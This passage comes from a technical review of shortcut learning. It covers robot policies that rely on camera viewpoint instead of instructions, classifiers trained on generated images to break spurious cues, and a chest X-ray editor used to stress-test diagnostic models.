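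SmolVLA, a smaller policy, never went to the wrong place, although it succeeded in only 10% of the swapped trials. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its pretrained image-and-text network with an earlier version, it went to the wrong place in 45% of those trials. The training data were the same, so the dependence on the viewpoint also comes from the network and its pretraining.

More variety did not always help, as extra bowl positions made no difference to Diffusion Policy's reliance on the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues suggest that the policy cannot tell which parts of the image matter because it receives no instruction. This is plausible, but they did not test the same policy with instructions, and Diffusion Policy also differs from the others in architecture.

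Another experiment raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten, one for each task. MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings fell to zero. The new viewpoints made the data more varied, but each one identified a single task. Similarly, in one of the real sub-datasets, the background changed along with the task over the weeks or hours of recording.

### Two cameras and a real arm

Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π0 to control a real robot arm. In 20 demonstrations, filmed by the left camera, the arm put a tissue bag on a plate, and in 20 others, filmed by the right camera, it put a snack bag there. Both bags were always on the table. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and had a shortcut score of 0.6.

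Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0. Each camera view now appeared with two instructions, so the view no longer determined the task, even though the added demonstrations never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left.

The researchers also used ZeroNVS, a model that redraws a scene from a new angle, to generate the missing view from the other camera for every picture. The success rate rose to 55% and the shortcut score fell to 0.15. With only ten trials per condition, the difference between 55% and 75% could be chance.

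Editing the objects also worked. In another set of demonstrations, a banana appeared only in front of the left camera, on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only in front of the right camera, with no tablecloth. A program cut the fruit out of each picture, filled the gap and pasted the other fruit in the same spot, so the recorded movement was still correct. It then put the original fruit back elsewhere as a distractor. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

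### How little a policy loses by ignoring language

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, explain why training so often permits this. Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. The lowest training loss a policy can reach is the uncertainty about the action that remains given its inputs. That is H(a | v, ℓ) for a policy that uses language and H(a | v) for one that ignores it. The difference is the information that the instruction adds about the action, which can't be greater than the uncertainty about the instruction itself:

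0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

If the scene almost determines the instruction, ε is small, and a policy that ignores language loses at most ε.

If a robot only ever opens the drawer in a particular kitchen scene, the scene determines the instruction, so H(ℓ | v) is 0 and a policy loses nothing by ignoring the instruction. When the same kitchen has four equally common tasks, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the tasks need completely different movements, a policy without language can at best give each a probability of one quarter, and it loses the full 2 bits. If all four begin with the same reach towards the counter, it loses nothing during that part.

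Training minimizes the average loss over the whole dataset. If 99 scenes have one task each, one scene has four, and every scene has the same number of recordings, ignoring language adds at most 0.02 bits to the average loss.

The bound shows that language brings little benefit, but it doesn't show that a policy will ignore language. Xu and colleagues add that a policy that ignores language is simpler, so training tends to produce one. SmolVLA is an exception, since it never followed the viewpoint in the two-task experiment, even though the viewpoint completely determined the instruction (ε = 0). Gerigk and colleagues found that earlier training on varied robot tasks made both SmolVLA and π0 more responsive to language at the start of fine-tuning, but this was enough to keep only SmolVLA from following the viewpoint.

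Xu and colleagues address this by training the action part on images alone first, then adding the instructions. The instructions still can't reduce the loss by more than ε, but by the time they are added, the policy has learned most of what it can from the images.

### Removing or changing the instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three policies on LIBERO with and without the instruction. They then wrote new instructions for 50 tasks that were possible in the LIBERO scenes but that the policies had rarely or never seen in those scenes during fine-tuning. For these, they counted how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the old one instead. The table gives the averages in per cent.

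| Policy | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction, new task done | New instruction, old task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The results without an instruction fit the information argument well. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% without an instruction and 98.4% with one. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the picture doesn't reveal the task. OpenVLA-OFT scored 10.0% there without an instruction, π0 scored 3.4% and π0.5 scored 10.2%. A policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random and carried it out perfectly would score 10%.

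Changing the instruction appears to be a better test of whether a policy depends on language than deleting it, because a policy that was never trained on empty instructions may malfunction when given one. π0's success falls to 18.5% without an instruction, which suggests that it relies on language a good deal, but when given a new instruction it still carried out the old task in 45% of trials. The two averages cover different sets of scenes, so the comparison is rough.

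A low score on a new instruction can also mean that the policy understood the instruction but lacked the skill to carry it out. To separate these explanations, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene in one group of new tasks. The average success rate of the three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The old object had therefore been drawing the arm away, but the policies still failed at most of the new tasks without it.

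Xu and colleagues report similar failures on LIBERO-PRO, a variant of the simulator in which the instruction can name a different object in the same scene. π0 and OpenVLA never succeeded, and π0.5 had a success rate of at most 1% in any suite. The best version of Xu and colleagues' two-stage training had success rates between 12% and 62%.

Some dependence can be countered without any retraining. Fang and colleagues ran the policy alongside one that sees only the images, and exaggerated the difference between their actions:

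action = a_images + ω (a_both − a_images)

An ω above 1 gives the instruction more weight. With a separately trained images-only policy, π0.5 completed 21.7% of the new tasks, up from 13.2%. It carried out the old task in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%.

### Broader and more realistic simulated data

The most direct use of a simulator is to vary the training scenes. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, can randomise textures, lighting, clutter, table height and the wording of instructions. In published results collected in *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 succeeded in 46.0% of trials in randomised scenes when trained only on clean scenes, and in 76.8% when trained on both. Success in clean scenes also rose, from 70.7% to 82.7%, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

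Simulated pictures still look artificial. Hui, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned simulated recordings into realistic video in *Seeing Realism from Simulation*. One model describes the recording, and a language model rewrites the description with other backgrounds and object colours. A video generator makes a new video from this description and a depth map of the original. The depth map preserves the shapes and positions of objects, so the recorded movements still match the new video.

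The researchers trained a policy called RDT-1B separately on each of several RoboTwin tasks. With the realistic videos, its success rate in randomised scenes rose from 29% to 39%. When they trained one policy on 32 tasks and replaced a tenth of the recordings, the success rate rose from 23% to 31% on the ten tasks they tested. A small share helped, as with the randomised levels in CoinRun, but nearly half of the gain came from a single task, adjusting a bottle. The average improvement on the other nine tasks was just under five percentage points.

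New backgrounds don't remove the link between objects and instructions. If a bottle appears only in the bottle-adjusting task, the same is true in the new videos, so the policy can still identify the task without using the instruction. Tests in randomised scenes can't detect this, because each task still has its usual objects.

### PerturBot

Liu and colleagues start from three behaviors that a policy can learn from successful demonstrations. It may reach for whatever is prominent in the wrist camera's view, because that is normally the target. It may grasp a bowl when told to push it, because "bowl" always appeared with grasping. It may also lift the gripper after closing it on nothing, because lifting always followed closing.

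PerturBot changes the training data in three ways. It inserts a distracting object into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so the recorded movement remains correct. It adds detailed descriptions of the objects and movements to the instructions. It also adds pieces of random and failed recordings, labelled with what the robot actually does in them. For example, a piece of a failed attempt to pick up a bowl might be labelled "move the empty gripper left and open it". Relabelling can't produce a behaviour that nobody recorded, such as recovering from a failed grasp.

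They also propose GroundFscore, a score that requires no robot trials. It compares the policy's action π before and after an edit to its input. Some edits, such as adding a distractor or paraphrasing the instruction, should not change the action. Others, such as naming another object, should change it by an amount Δ, which is known because experts record the correct actions. The symbol a denotes the correct action before the edit.

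R = average of ‖π(edited) − π(original)‖ / ‖a‖, over edits that should change nothing

S = average of ⟨π(edited) − π(original), Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖², over edits that should change the action by Δ

GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

R measures unwanted reactions, and S is the share of the required change that the policy makes. Both are limited to the range 0 to 1. A policy with R = 0.2 and S = 0.5 scores about 0.62. A policy that never reacts to anything has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores 0, although its flip rate would be perfect.

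In tests where a real robot had to put a named object into a named container, PerturBot raised π0.5's success rate from 42% to 84% over 50 layouts. Twice as many ordinary demonstrations raised it only to 48%. They raised the average GroundFscore only from 0.24 to 0.25, compared with 0.57 for PerturBot. The extra demonstrations contained the same regularities as the old ones, much as another 100,000 CoinRun levels would still have had the coin at the end.

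The inserted distractors resemble the edits used for the visual part of GroundFscore, so some improvement on that part was to be expected. Trials on the robot are better evidence. When a distractor was near the wrist camera, the ordinary policy reached for it in 68% of trials, compared with 20% for PerturBot's policy. When the instruction named that same object, PerturBot's policy selected it in 90% of trials, so it hadn't just learned to avoid such objects. A policy without a wrist camera reached for the distractor in only 12% of trials, but found the named object in 48%.

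When Liu and colleagues put the distractors anywhere in the picture, including in the path of the grasp, success dropped to 40%, slightly below the ordinary policy's rate. A movement that was correct on an empty table may be wrong with an object in the way, so the edited pictures had wrong labels.

### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues left the data alone and changed the training. In task scrubbing, an additional classifier tries to guess the task from the policy's visual features. The total loss is

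L = L_action + w L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. The classifier learns to make this error small, but the training signal is reversed before it reaches the visual features, which therefore change in ways that make the error larger. The view becomes an unreliable guide to the task while the instruction remains a reliable one.

The table shows results on LIBERO at the largest viewpoint difference, as percentages averaged over three training runs. The wrong-place columns give the share of swapped trials in which the robot followed the viewpoint.

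| Policy | Success, swapped: before | After | Wrong place: before | After | Success, training pairings: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 | 26 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 44 |
| π0 | 0 | 48 | 99 | 0 | 70 | 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 28 | 66 | 45 |

Scrubbing removed the observed dependence in MiniVLA and π0. SmolVLA had shown no such dependence, but its success on swapped pairings also rose. Scrubbing worked in two of the three π0.5 runs, but in the other the policy still went to the wrong place about 90% of the time. In a RoboTwin test where the background colour indicated the task, scrubbing raised π0.5's success with swapped colours from 0% to 39% but lowered its success with the training colours from 97% to 57%.

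The policies still encoded the cue but made little use of it. A new classifier trained afterwards could recover the task from the visual features. Forcing the policy to attend less to the image was a poor substitute, because π0 still went to the wrong place in 68% of swapped trials even though the internal features now responded mainly to language.

Scrubbing requires no new recordings, and nobody has to know what the cue is. But Gerigk and colleagues chose the weight w for each policy partly by how well the policy did on swapped pairings, so tuning still required examples in which the cue was wrong. They tested only pairs of tasks. With many tasks, the objects on the table legitimately indicate what the robot might have to do, and making the task harder to infer from the image could damage features that the policy needs. Adding data avoids that risk, but someone has to identify the cue and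 find an edit that leaves the recorded movement correct.

### Labels that only a simulator can supply

The remedies so far change the images or the training but keep the recorded movements as labels. A simulator can also rerun a scene with one thing changed to produce labels that no recording contains. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, did this to find out which surrounding vehicles matter to a self-driving car. A recording of a busy junction shows the car braking, but not whether it would have braked without one of the other vehicles.

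They generated scenes at a T-junction with the traffic simulator SUMO and planned the car's path with Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware first plans a path for the next five seconds with no other vehicles present. It then plans again with a single vehicle added. The label for that vehicle is the average distance between the two plans:

relevance = average over planned moments τ of ‖position(τ, empty road) − position(τ, one vehicle added)‖

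In one scene, a vehicle turning left across the junction forced the car to slow down and had a relevance of 6.1 metres. Another vehicle stopped to give way and had a relevance of 0. Lusvarghi and colleagues say that people who labelled an earlier dataset marked a vehicle in that situation as important, presumably because it looked dangerous.

Earlier methods instead removed vehicles from the full scene. Suppose the car is waiting to turn left and two approaching vehicles each block it. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still blocks the turn, so both would be labeled irrelevant. Adding each vehicle alone to an empty road makes the car stop, so both are correctly labeled relevant.

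Adding vehicles one at a time has the opposite weakness. An oncoming car may have no effect on an empty road but force a stop when a parked van blocks the lane. The method would label that car irrelevant. The labels also describe what Autoware does, which may not be what a good driver would do. If its planner wrongly ignored a vehicle, that vehicle would get a relevance of 0.

Lusvarghi and colleagues used 10,000 scenes to train LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, to predict relevance from the vehicles' positions, speeds and expected paths. On held-out data, its typical error was 0.5 metres and it explained 79% of the variation in the labels. That error isn't negligible, because the two figures imply that the labels had a standard deviation of only about 1.1 metres, although they ranged up to 10.4. The model takes under a millisecond per vehicle, fast enough to use while driving.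 It was tested only at the simulated junction where it was trained, so it may have learned features of that junction that don't matter elsewhere.

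## Photo classifiers trained on balanced generated images

Lusvarghi and colleagues trained and tested their model in the same simulator, but a photo classifier has to work on real photographs. Researchers therefore usually mix generated images with real ones when training it. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) argue that such a mixture can hide a spurious correlation without removing it.

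Two earlier methods add generated images to the training data. One adds them to the rare groups until every combination of class and cue has the same number of images. The other leaves the real data unchanged and adds a generated set in which all combinations are equally common. With either method, a network that can tell generated images from photographs may keep using the cue on the photographs.

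### A rule that beats recognising the animal

Filling up the rare groups in the cow and camel example gives this training set:

| | Real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 0 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 450 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 450 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 0 |

The 1,900 images are balanced overall, but a network can still exploit the background by predicting the animal usually found on it in photographs and the other animal in generated images. That rule is right on 950 photographs and all 900 generated images, or 97.4% of the total, while recognising the animal gives only 90%. On new photographs, the rule is the same as the old one of following the background, so the network gets every cow on sand wrong.

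If the network correctly identifies the source of an image with probability q, the rule classifies 50 + 1,800q images correctly. Recognising the animal gets 1,710 right, so the rule does better only if q is above about 92%. That may not be hard to reach, because image generators leave traces in their images.

Adding 900 balanced images instead, 225 in each group, makes such a rule less useful. A network that follows the background in photographs and the animal in generated images classifies 1,760 images correctly (92.6%). However, the background alone still gives the correct label for 1,400 images (73.7%), so it remains a useful cue even for a network that can't distinguish photographs from generated images.

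Qraitem and colleagues prove that no amount of generated data can avoid the problem. Let Y be the class, B the cue and G the source (real or generated). For every dataset made by adding generated images to spuriously correlated real ones,

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

This is because generated images don't change the proportions among the real ones. Cows appear in 95% of the 500 real photographs with grass and 5% of the 500 with sand. Both shares would have to equal the overall share of cows, which is impossible because they differ. The theorem is about the data, so it doesn't show that a network will use the source.

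### Generated images first, real photographs second

From Fake to Real first trains the network only on generated images, with the same number for each combination of class and cue, and then continues training it only on real photographs. Because no stage mixes the two sources, training doesn't push the network to learn a different rule for each.

Qraitem and colleagues tested this on three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, which contains celebrity faces, the task was to recognise a smile and the cue was gender. In UTK-Face, the task was to recognise gender and the cue was age. In SpuCo Animals, the classes were big dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, and the cue was the background. They dropped images from the rare groups so that cue-aligned images made up 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9% of the data (95% and above for SpuCo Animals). They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image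 model, using prompts that named the cue and the class. All the methods used the same number of generated images.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The ResNet-50 figures are averages across correlation levels, and a dash marks a result that the paper gives only in a chart.

| Dataset and network | Real images only | Rare groups filled up | Balanced set added | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
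| SpuCo Animals, ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 59.5 | 48.9 | 72.6 |
| UTK-Face, ResNet-50 | – | 36.5 | 40.2 | 56.2 |
| CelebA-HQ, ResNet-50 | 58.9 | – | – | 82.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, vision transformer | 54.2 | 64.9 | 60.1 | 82.8 |

The two-stage method performed best by a wide margin, and its advantage grew with the strength of the correlation. On the two face datasets, results for the mixtures got much worse as the correlation approached 99.9%, while the two-stage results stayed fairly stable. But a worst-group accuracy of 56.2% on UTK-Face is still poor for a task with two answers, so the method reduced the classifier's reliance on the spurious correlation there without removing it.

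### Did the networks use the source?

Qraitem and colleagues found that networks trained on a mixture of real and generated images had internal features that formed separate clusters for the two kinds of image. After two-stage training, the clusters were closer together. The separation shows that the mixed networks encoded whether an image was real or generated, but not that they used this information to classify images.

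Measuring accuracy separately on real photographs and generated images is more informative. With a balanced set added to SpuCo Animals, the worst group was 28 points below the average of all groups on photographs but only 10 points below it on generated images, as would be expected if the network relies on the background mainly in photographs. When the rare groups were filled up instead, the gaps were 16 and 14 points. A network that follows the mixed rule should show a gap on both sources in that case, but it should also answer against the background in generated images. Worst-group accuracy can't show whether it does, because it doesn't reveal which group was worst. A better test would measure, separately for each source, how the answer changes when only the background changes.

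Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. They pixelated and blurred the generated faces for UTK-Face and added noise, which should make the faces easier to distinguish from photographs. If the mixtures failed mainly because the networks recognised the source of each image, this change should have reduced worst-group accuracy far more for the mixtures than for the two-stage method. It fell by about 7 points for both mixtures and by 5.6 points for the two-stage method. Perhaps the networks could already distinguish the unaltered generated faces from photographs perfectly, or perhaps the source matters less than the explanation implies.

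The problem also becomes smaller if training accounts for whether each image is real or generated. Qraitem and colleagues treated real and generated images as separate groups and applied existing group-balancing methods. With a balanced set added, this raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets, from 52.6% to as much as 69.0%. The two-stage method reached 70.3% without these methods and about 73% with them.

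### Which parts of the method matter

On SpuCo Animals, training only on generated images gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, and training only on real photographs gave 30.6%. Training on generated images first and real photographs second, the intended order, gave 72.6%, while the reverse order gave 59.6%. The average accuracy over all groups was about 83% in both orders, so the order mainly affected the worst group.

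For CelebA-HQ, Qraitem and colleagues also pretrained a network on generated faces with the same correlation between gender and smiling as the real ones. This raised worst-group accuracy from 58.9% to 69.6%, while pretraining on balanced generated faces raised it to 82.3%. Nearly half of the improvement with balanced faces therefore came from having more images rather than from balancing them. If they had compared balanced faces only with using no generated images, the whole gain would have appeared to come from balancing.

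The prompts have to include the spurious cue. When gender was left out of the prompt, worst-group accuracy was 77.6%, probably because Stable Diffusion does not generate equal numbers of men and women for each class by default.

### Why the second stage does not restore the cue

The second stage trains the network on the original photographs, where classifying by background is right 95% of the time and classifying by the animal is right only 90% of the time. The theorem applies to these photographs as to any mixture. Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the network might "relearn the bias" at this point. Similarly, the network trained on stylised pictures and then on ordinary ImageNet photographs went back to classifying by texture.

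One likely reason it doesn't happen here is that the second stage changes the weights very little. Qraitem and colleagues chose the learning rate for each dataset and level of correlation, sometimes going as low as 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹. With their optimiser, one step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁹ would move it by only about 0.00001. Lubana and colleagues found that fine-tuning with small steps leaves a network's mechanism in place. Their networks kept relying on the cue, so the same effect here would keep the network relying on the core feature.

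The second stage raised worst-group accuracy on SpuCo Animals from 51.2% to 72.6%, which is surprising if the weights hardly moved. Batch normalisation may partly explain the gain. This component rescales a network's internal signals using their average and spread, and it updates these statistics as images pass through, whatever the learning rate. The researchers allowed these updates on SpuCo Animals but froze batch normalisation on UTK-Face. The updates could have adapted the network to real photographs without teaching it much about backgrounds, but the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

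The validation set used for tuning was made to include at least ten images from every group so that worst-group accuracy could be estimated. Someone must therefore have labelled images in which the cue is misleading. The learning rates may be low because higher ones made the classifier rely on the cue again.

### Fine-tuning the generator on each group

In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the second stage of training safer by retraining only the last layer on the real photographs. This leaves the earlier layers as they were after training on balanced generated images.

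They also change the generator. Stable Diffusion has absorbed some of the same correlations as the classifiers. When they asked it for a waterbird on land, more than half of the images contained water, even with an explicit instruction to leave water out. Its photographs also look different from those in Waterbirds, whose makers pasted cut-out birds onto backgrounds. Basu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the generator on the dataset itself, in three ways:

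- LoRA trains a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones alone. They trained one such set for each group, such as blond men.
- DreamBooth ties the look of a few example images to a new word, which one can then use in prompts. They trained one model on 100 images from each group.
- Clustered DreamBooth first sorts each group into clusters of similar images and trains a model on each cluster, because a single model has trouble covering all the variety among, say, blond men.

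They generated 5,000 images per group and used CLIP to keep the 75% that best matched the class description and the group's real images.

When 99.9% of photographs follow the correlation, the rare groups are too small to train a generator. A dataset the size of Waterbirds would contain only about five photographs that break it. Basu and colleagues instead generated images of the rare groups with models trained on the common ones. For instance, they used the model trained on blond women to generate blond men. Leaving the new DreamBooth word out of the prompt made the results more accurate.

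The table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on the original datasets and on versions with a 99.9% correlation. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious cue. Group DRO reweights groups, giving the most weight to those with the highest error, and uses no generated images.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% |
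|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| From Fake to Real | 69.5 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 55.0 |
| Stable Diffusion as it is | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 | 61.5 | 82.3 | 73.5 | 68.6 | 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.5 |

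Reweighting performs best on all three original datasets. Giving more weight to the 56 photographs in Waterbirds' smallest group evidently works better than generating thousands of substitutes. At 99.9% correlation, the last four methods in the table beat Group DRO by at least 30 points on every dataset. Five photographs contain too little variety to learn from, however much weight they get, whereas a generator can draw on what it learned about birds and landscapes in training.

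Generating images only helps if the generator can produce the missing combination. For the UTKFace version with a 99.9% correlation, generators trained on photographs of boys had to produce images of girls. Some of the results still showed boys, and others were grey or looked nothing like the dataset. The filter had almost no real photographs of girls for comparison, so it could not remove images that matched the description but not the dataset. Stable Diffusion without any fine-tuning did better on this version.

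From Fake to Real's low score on CelebA at 99.9% seems to come from a more general training failure, not from the second stage restoring the gender cue. A network that relied on gender would be right on nearly all the images in the two common groups. With at least 22.8% accuracy in the other two, it would average above 60% over the four groups, but the actual average was only 47.7%. Basu and colleagues, who ran the method themselves, do warn that training the whole network on real photographs risks restoring the cue unless one tunes it extensively.

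The second training stage gives clearer evidence about whether the network relearns the correlation. After training on Clustered DreamBooth images, retraining the last layer on real photographs raised worst-group accuracy from 87.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 83.9% to 84.1% on CelebA, although the photographs still contained the correlation. Retraining on a balanced selection of photographs was no better. If the earlier layers had made the background easy to use, the last layer should have picked it up again, as happens in ordinary training.

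Basu and colleagues also mixed the same generated images with the real ones in a single training stage. Adding a balanced set gave 77.9% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, about the same on CelebA as with no generated images. The size of the set could explain the CelebA result, since some 15,000 generated images can't do much among 162,770 photographs. But a mixture in which all groups were equally large did no better on CelebA, with 46.7%, which is harder to explain unless the network treated real and generated images differently. Mixing did little harm on UTKFace (74.8% against 76.0%), so the problem is not universal.

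### Generating rare images without labels for the cue

All of these methods require knowing the cue and which images contain it. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) try to do without this information. They cluster the images of each class by their CLIP features, assuming that images with the same background tend to fall in the same cluster. They then assign each cluster a new word and fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 to associate that word with the cluster's images.

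They then generate as many images as the training set contains, choosing small clusters more often. If cluster k has N_k images, then

chance of choosing cluster k = (1 / N_k) / sum over all clusters j of (1 / N_j)

A cluster of 25 images therefore gets twenty times as many new images as a cluster of 500. If the clustering split a set of near-identical pictures into ten small clusters, that set would get far too many new images, so Luo and colleagues first merge clusters whose words have become similar.

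The clusters match the cue well on CelebA, where 98.2% of images share the most common gender in their cluster, compared with about 58% if each hair colour had a single cluster. On Waterbirds, 93.7% of images share the most common background in their cluster, which is less impressive because a single cluster per class would give 86%.

SAGE trains a classifier on the real and generated images together and then retrains its last layer on a small generated set with equally many images from each merged cluster. The results show how much these two steps contribute to worst-group accuracy:

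| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Real images and ordinary Stable Diffusion images | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| Real images and images from rare clusters | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Real images, last layer retrained on the generated set | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Both steps (SAGE) | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, almost all of the gain comes from retraining the last layer on about 500 generated images. Mixing thousands of generated images into the training data helped much less. The cow and camel example suggests why. If the clusters matched the four groups exactly, this sampling would add 475 images to each rare group and 25 to each common one. The background would then indicate the wrong class in 95% of the generated images and the right class in 95% of the real ones. A classifier could be right on 95% of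 the whole set by following the background in real images and doing the opposite in generated ones. This rule doesn't work when the last layer trains only on balanced generated images, because the background doesn't predict the class in them.

The fourth row shows the result for the best of three generated-set sizes. On Waterbirds, the other two sizes gave 84.1% and 85.9%. Someone without labelled examples of the rare groups has no obvious way to choose among the three sizes.

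MetaShift measures how well a network classifies cats and dogs against an unfamiliar background. In training, cats appear with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes, but all the test pictures show a shelf. The training cues are never misleading in the test because they are absent.

Where labels for the cue exist, reweighting still does as well as training on generated images, or better, on the two standard datasets. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, Deep Feature Reweighting with real labelled images beats SAGE on Waterbirds and has a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% on CelebA. In their own test on CelebA, a hand-picked balanced set of real images gave only 62.8%, far below the generated set, but they used a single random selection and left out the averaging and weight penalty that normally make the method stable.

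### Penalising sensitivity to the background

A balanced set makes the background useless for predicting the label, but it doesn't indicate which part of the picture is the bird. Nagano and colleagues give the network this information using their record of where each pixel came from.

The mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. How it is computed depends on how the image was made. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so the source of every pixel is known. When a generative model edits the background of a photograph, the mask comes from comparing the photograph before and after the edit. Pixels that changed a lot count as background, and the rest count as the object.

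The penalty uses the gradient of the network's score f_y for the correct class, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For an edited image x,

L_total = L_class + α ‖ (1 − M) × gradient of f_y(x) ‖²

where L_class is the ordinary loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the score for "cow" is twice the brightness of a pixel on the cow plus three times the brightness of a pixel on the grass. The gradient is 2 on the cow and 3 on the grass, so the penalty is 3² = 9. Training can reduce it only by giving the grass less weight, and the weight on the cow costs nothing. For CutMix images, which have two labels, the penalty covers each class's sensitivity to the other photograph's pixels.

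On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 62.2% accuracy. Adding 839 photographs with edited backgrounds raised it to 71.4%, and also adding the penalty raised it to 80.7%. These figures measure overall accuracy, so the worst group may have gained less. On a collection of 200 bird species without a planted link to the background, the penalty added only 0.3 points over edited photographs alone, as expected if it works by reducing dependence on the background.

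The penalty helped only when it used the correct pixel mask. Nagano and colleagues tested how well a network trained on CutMix images locates birds in ordinary photographs. The network scored 62.3% without the penalty and 65.1% with it. The score fell to 60.5% when they replaced the mask with random values, and to 61.1% when they penalised sensitivity to the whole image.

Masks made by comparing pictures before and after editing are often inaccurate. Enlarging or shrinking the object region by 30% lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by less than one point, but this only introduces errors around the outline, which are relatively harmless. When the editor leaves a patch of water unchanged, the patch is treated as part of the bird and the network can use it without penalty. The penalty also discourages the network from using the core feature if the editor alters the bird.

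The penalty also covers only small changes. A network could score grass and sand very differently even if its output barely changes when a blade of grass gets slightly brighter, so a low gradient doesn't guarantee a low flip rate. Because the record exists only for synthetic images, a network that can distinguish them from untouched photographs could still rely on the background in the photographs.

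## Chest X-ray models that read one disease from another

Chest X-ray models usually report several findings for each scan, and each finding can become a cue for the others. This differs from waterbird photographs, where the model labels only the bird and the cue is the background. Someone with fluid in the lungs often has an enlarged heart, so a model can raise its estimated probability of one after detecting the other. It will do well on ordinary test scans, where the diseases occur together, but it may be wrong about a patient who has only one of them.

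In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an editor that adds one named finding to a chest X-ray and is designed to leave the rest unchanged. They used it to test whether existing models rely on one disease to detect another, and then to train a new model.

### Adding a disease to a healthy scan

RoentMod combines two existing programs without further training. One is RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. It generates an X-ray from a text description, but the X-ray doesn't show any particular patient. The other is Stable Diffusion's image-to-image editor, which alters an existing picture but was built for everyday images. RoentMod runs the editor's procedure with RoentGen's text encoder and denoising network.

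The program compresses the scan, adds random noise, and removes the noise in steps while steering the result towards a prompt such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise the program adds. Higher values allow larger changes but risk losing the patient's own anatomy. Cooke and colleagues chose 0.4 after a radiologist compared settings on five scans.

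To check the edits, Cooke and colleagues took 100 scans whose reports mentioned no disease and added each of eight findings separately, making 800 edited scans. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read half without knowing the prompts, and together they judged 745 (93%) realistic. The requested finding was visible in 92% of scans for an enlarged heart, 97% for edema (fluid in the lungs), 93% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), 89% for pneumonia, and 99% each for hernia and lung mass. The later tests left out the other two findings, emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%).

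The realism figure may be too high. The 800 scans included no real ones, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how many real scans the readers would have called artificial. The researchers also scored realism from optional notes that readers could write if a scan looked odd, rather than asking them directly about realism.

Unrequested findings are a bigger problem. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the scans edited to show edema, and in 35–50% of those edited to show any other finding. Edema often results from heart disease, so the first figure is medically plausible, but a hernia doesn't enlarge the heart. RoentGen may have learned the association from MIMIC-CXR, where 21% of the scans show an enlarged heart. If so, the editor contains some of the correlations it is supposed to break. Including real scans would also have shown how often the readers saw an enlarged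 heart before any editing.

### The stress test on four existing models

Cooke and colleagues ran four published models on normal scans and on edited versions with one finding added. Two came from the open-source library TorchXRayVision. One was trained on four hospital collections, and the other only on NIH ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. The other two, Google's ElixrB and the open model Ark+, are foundation models, which are trained on large and varied data and can be used for many tasks.

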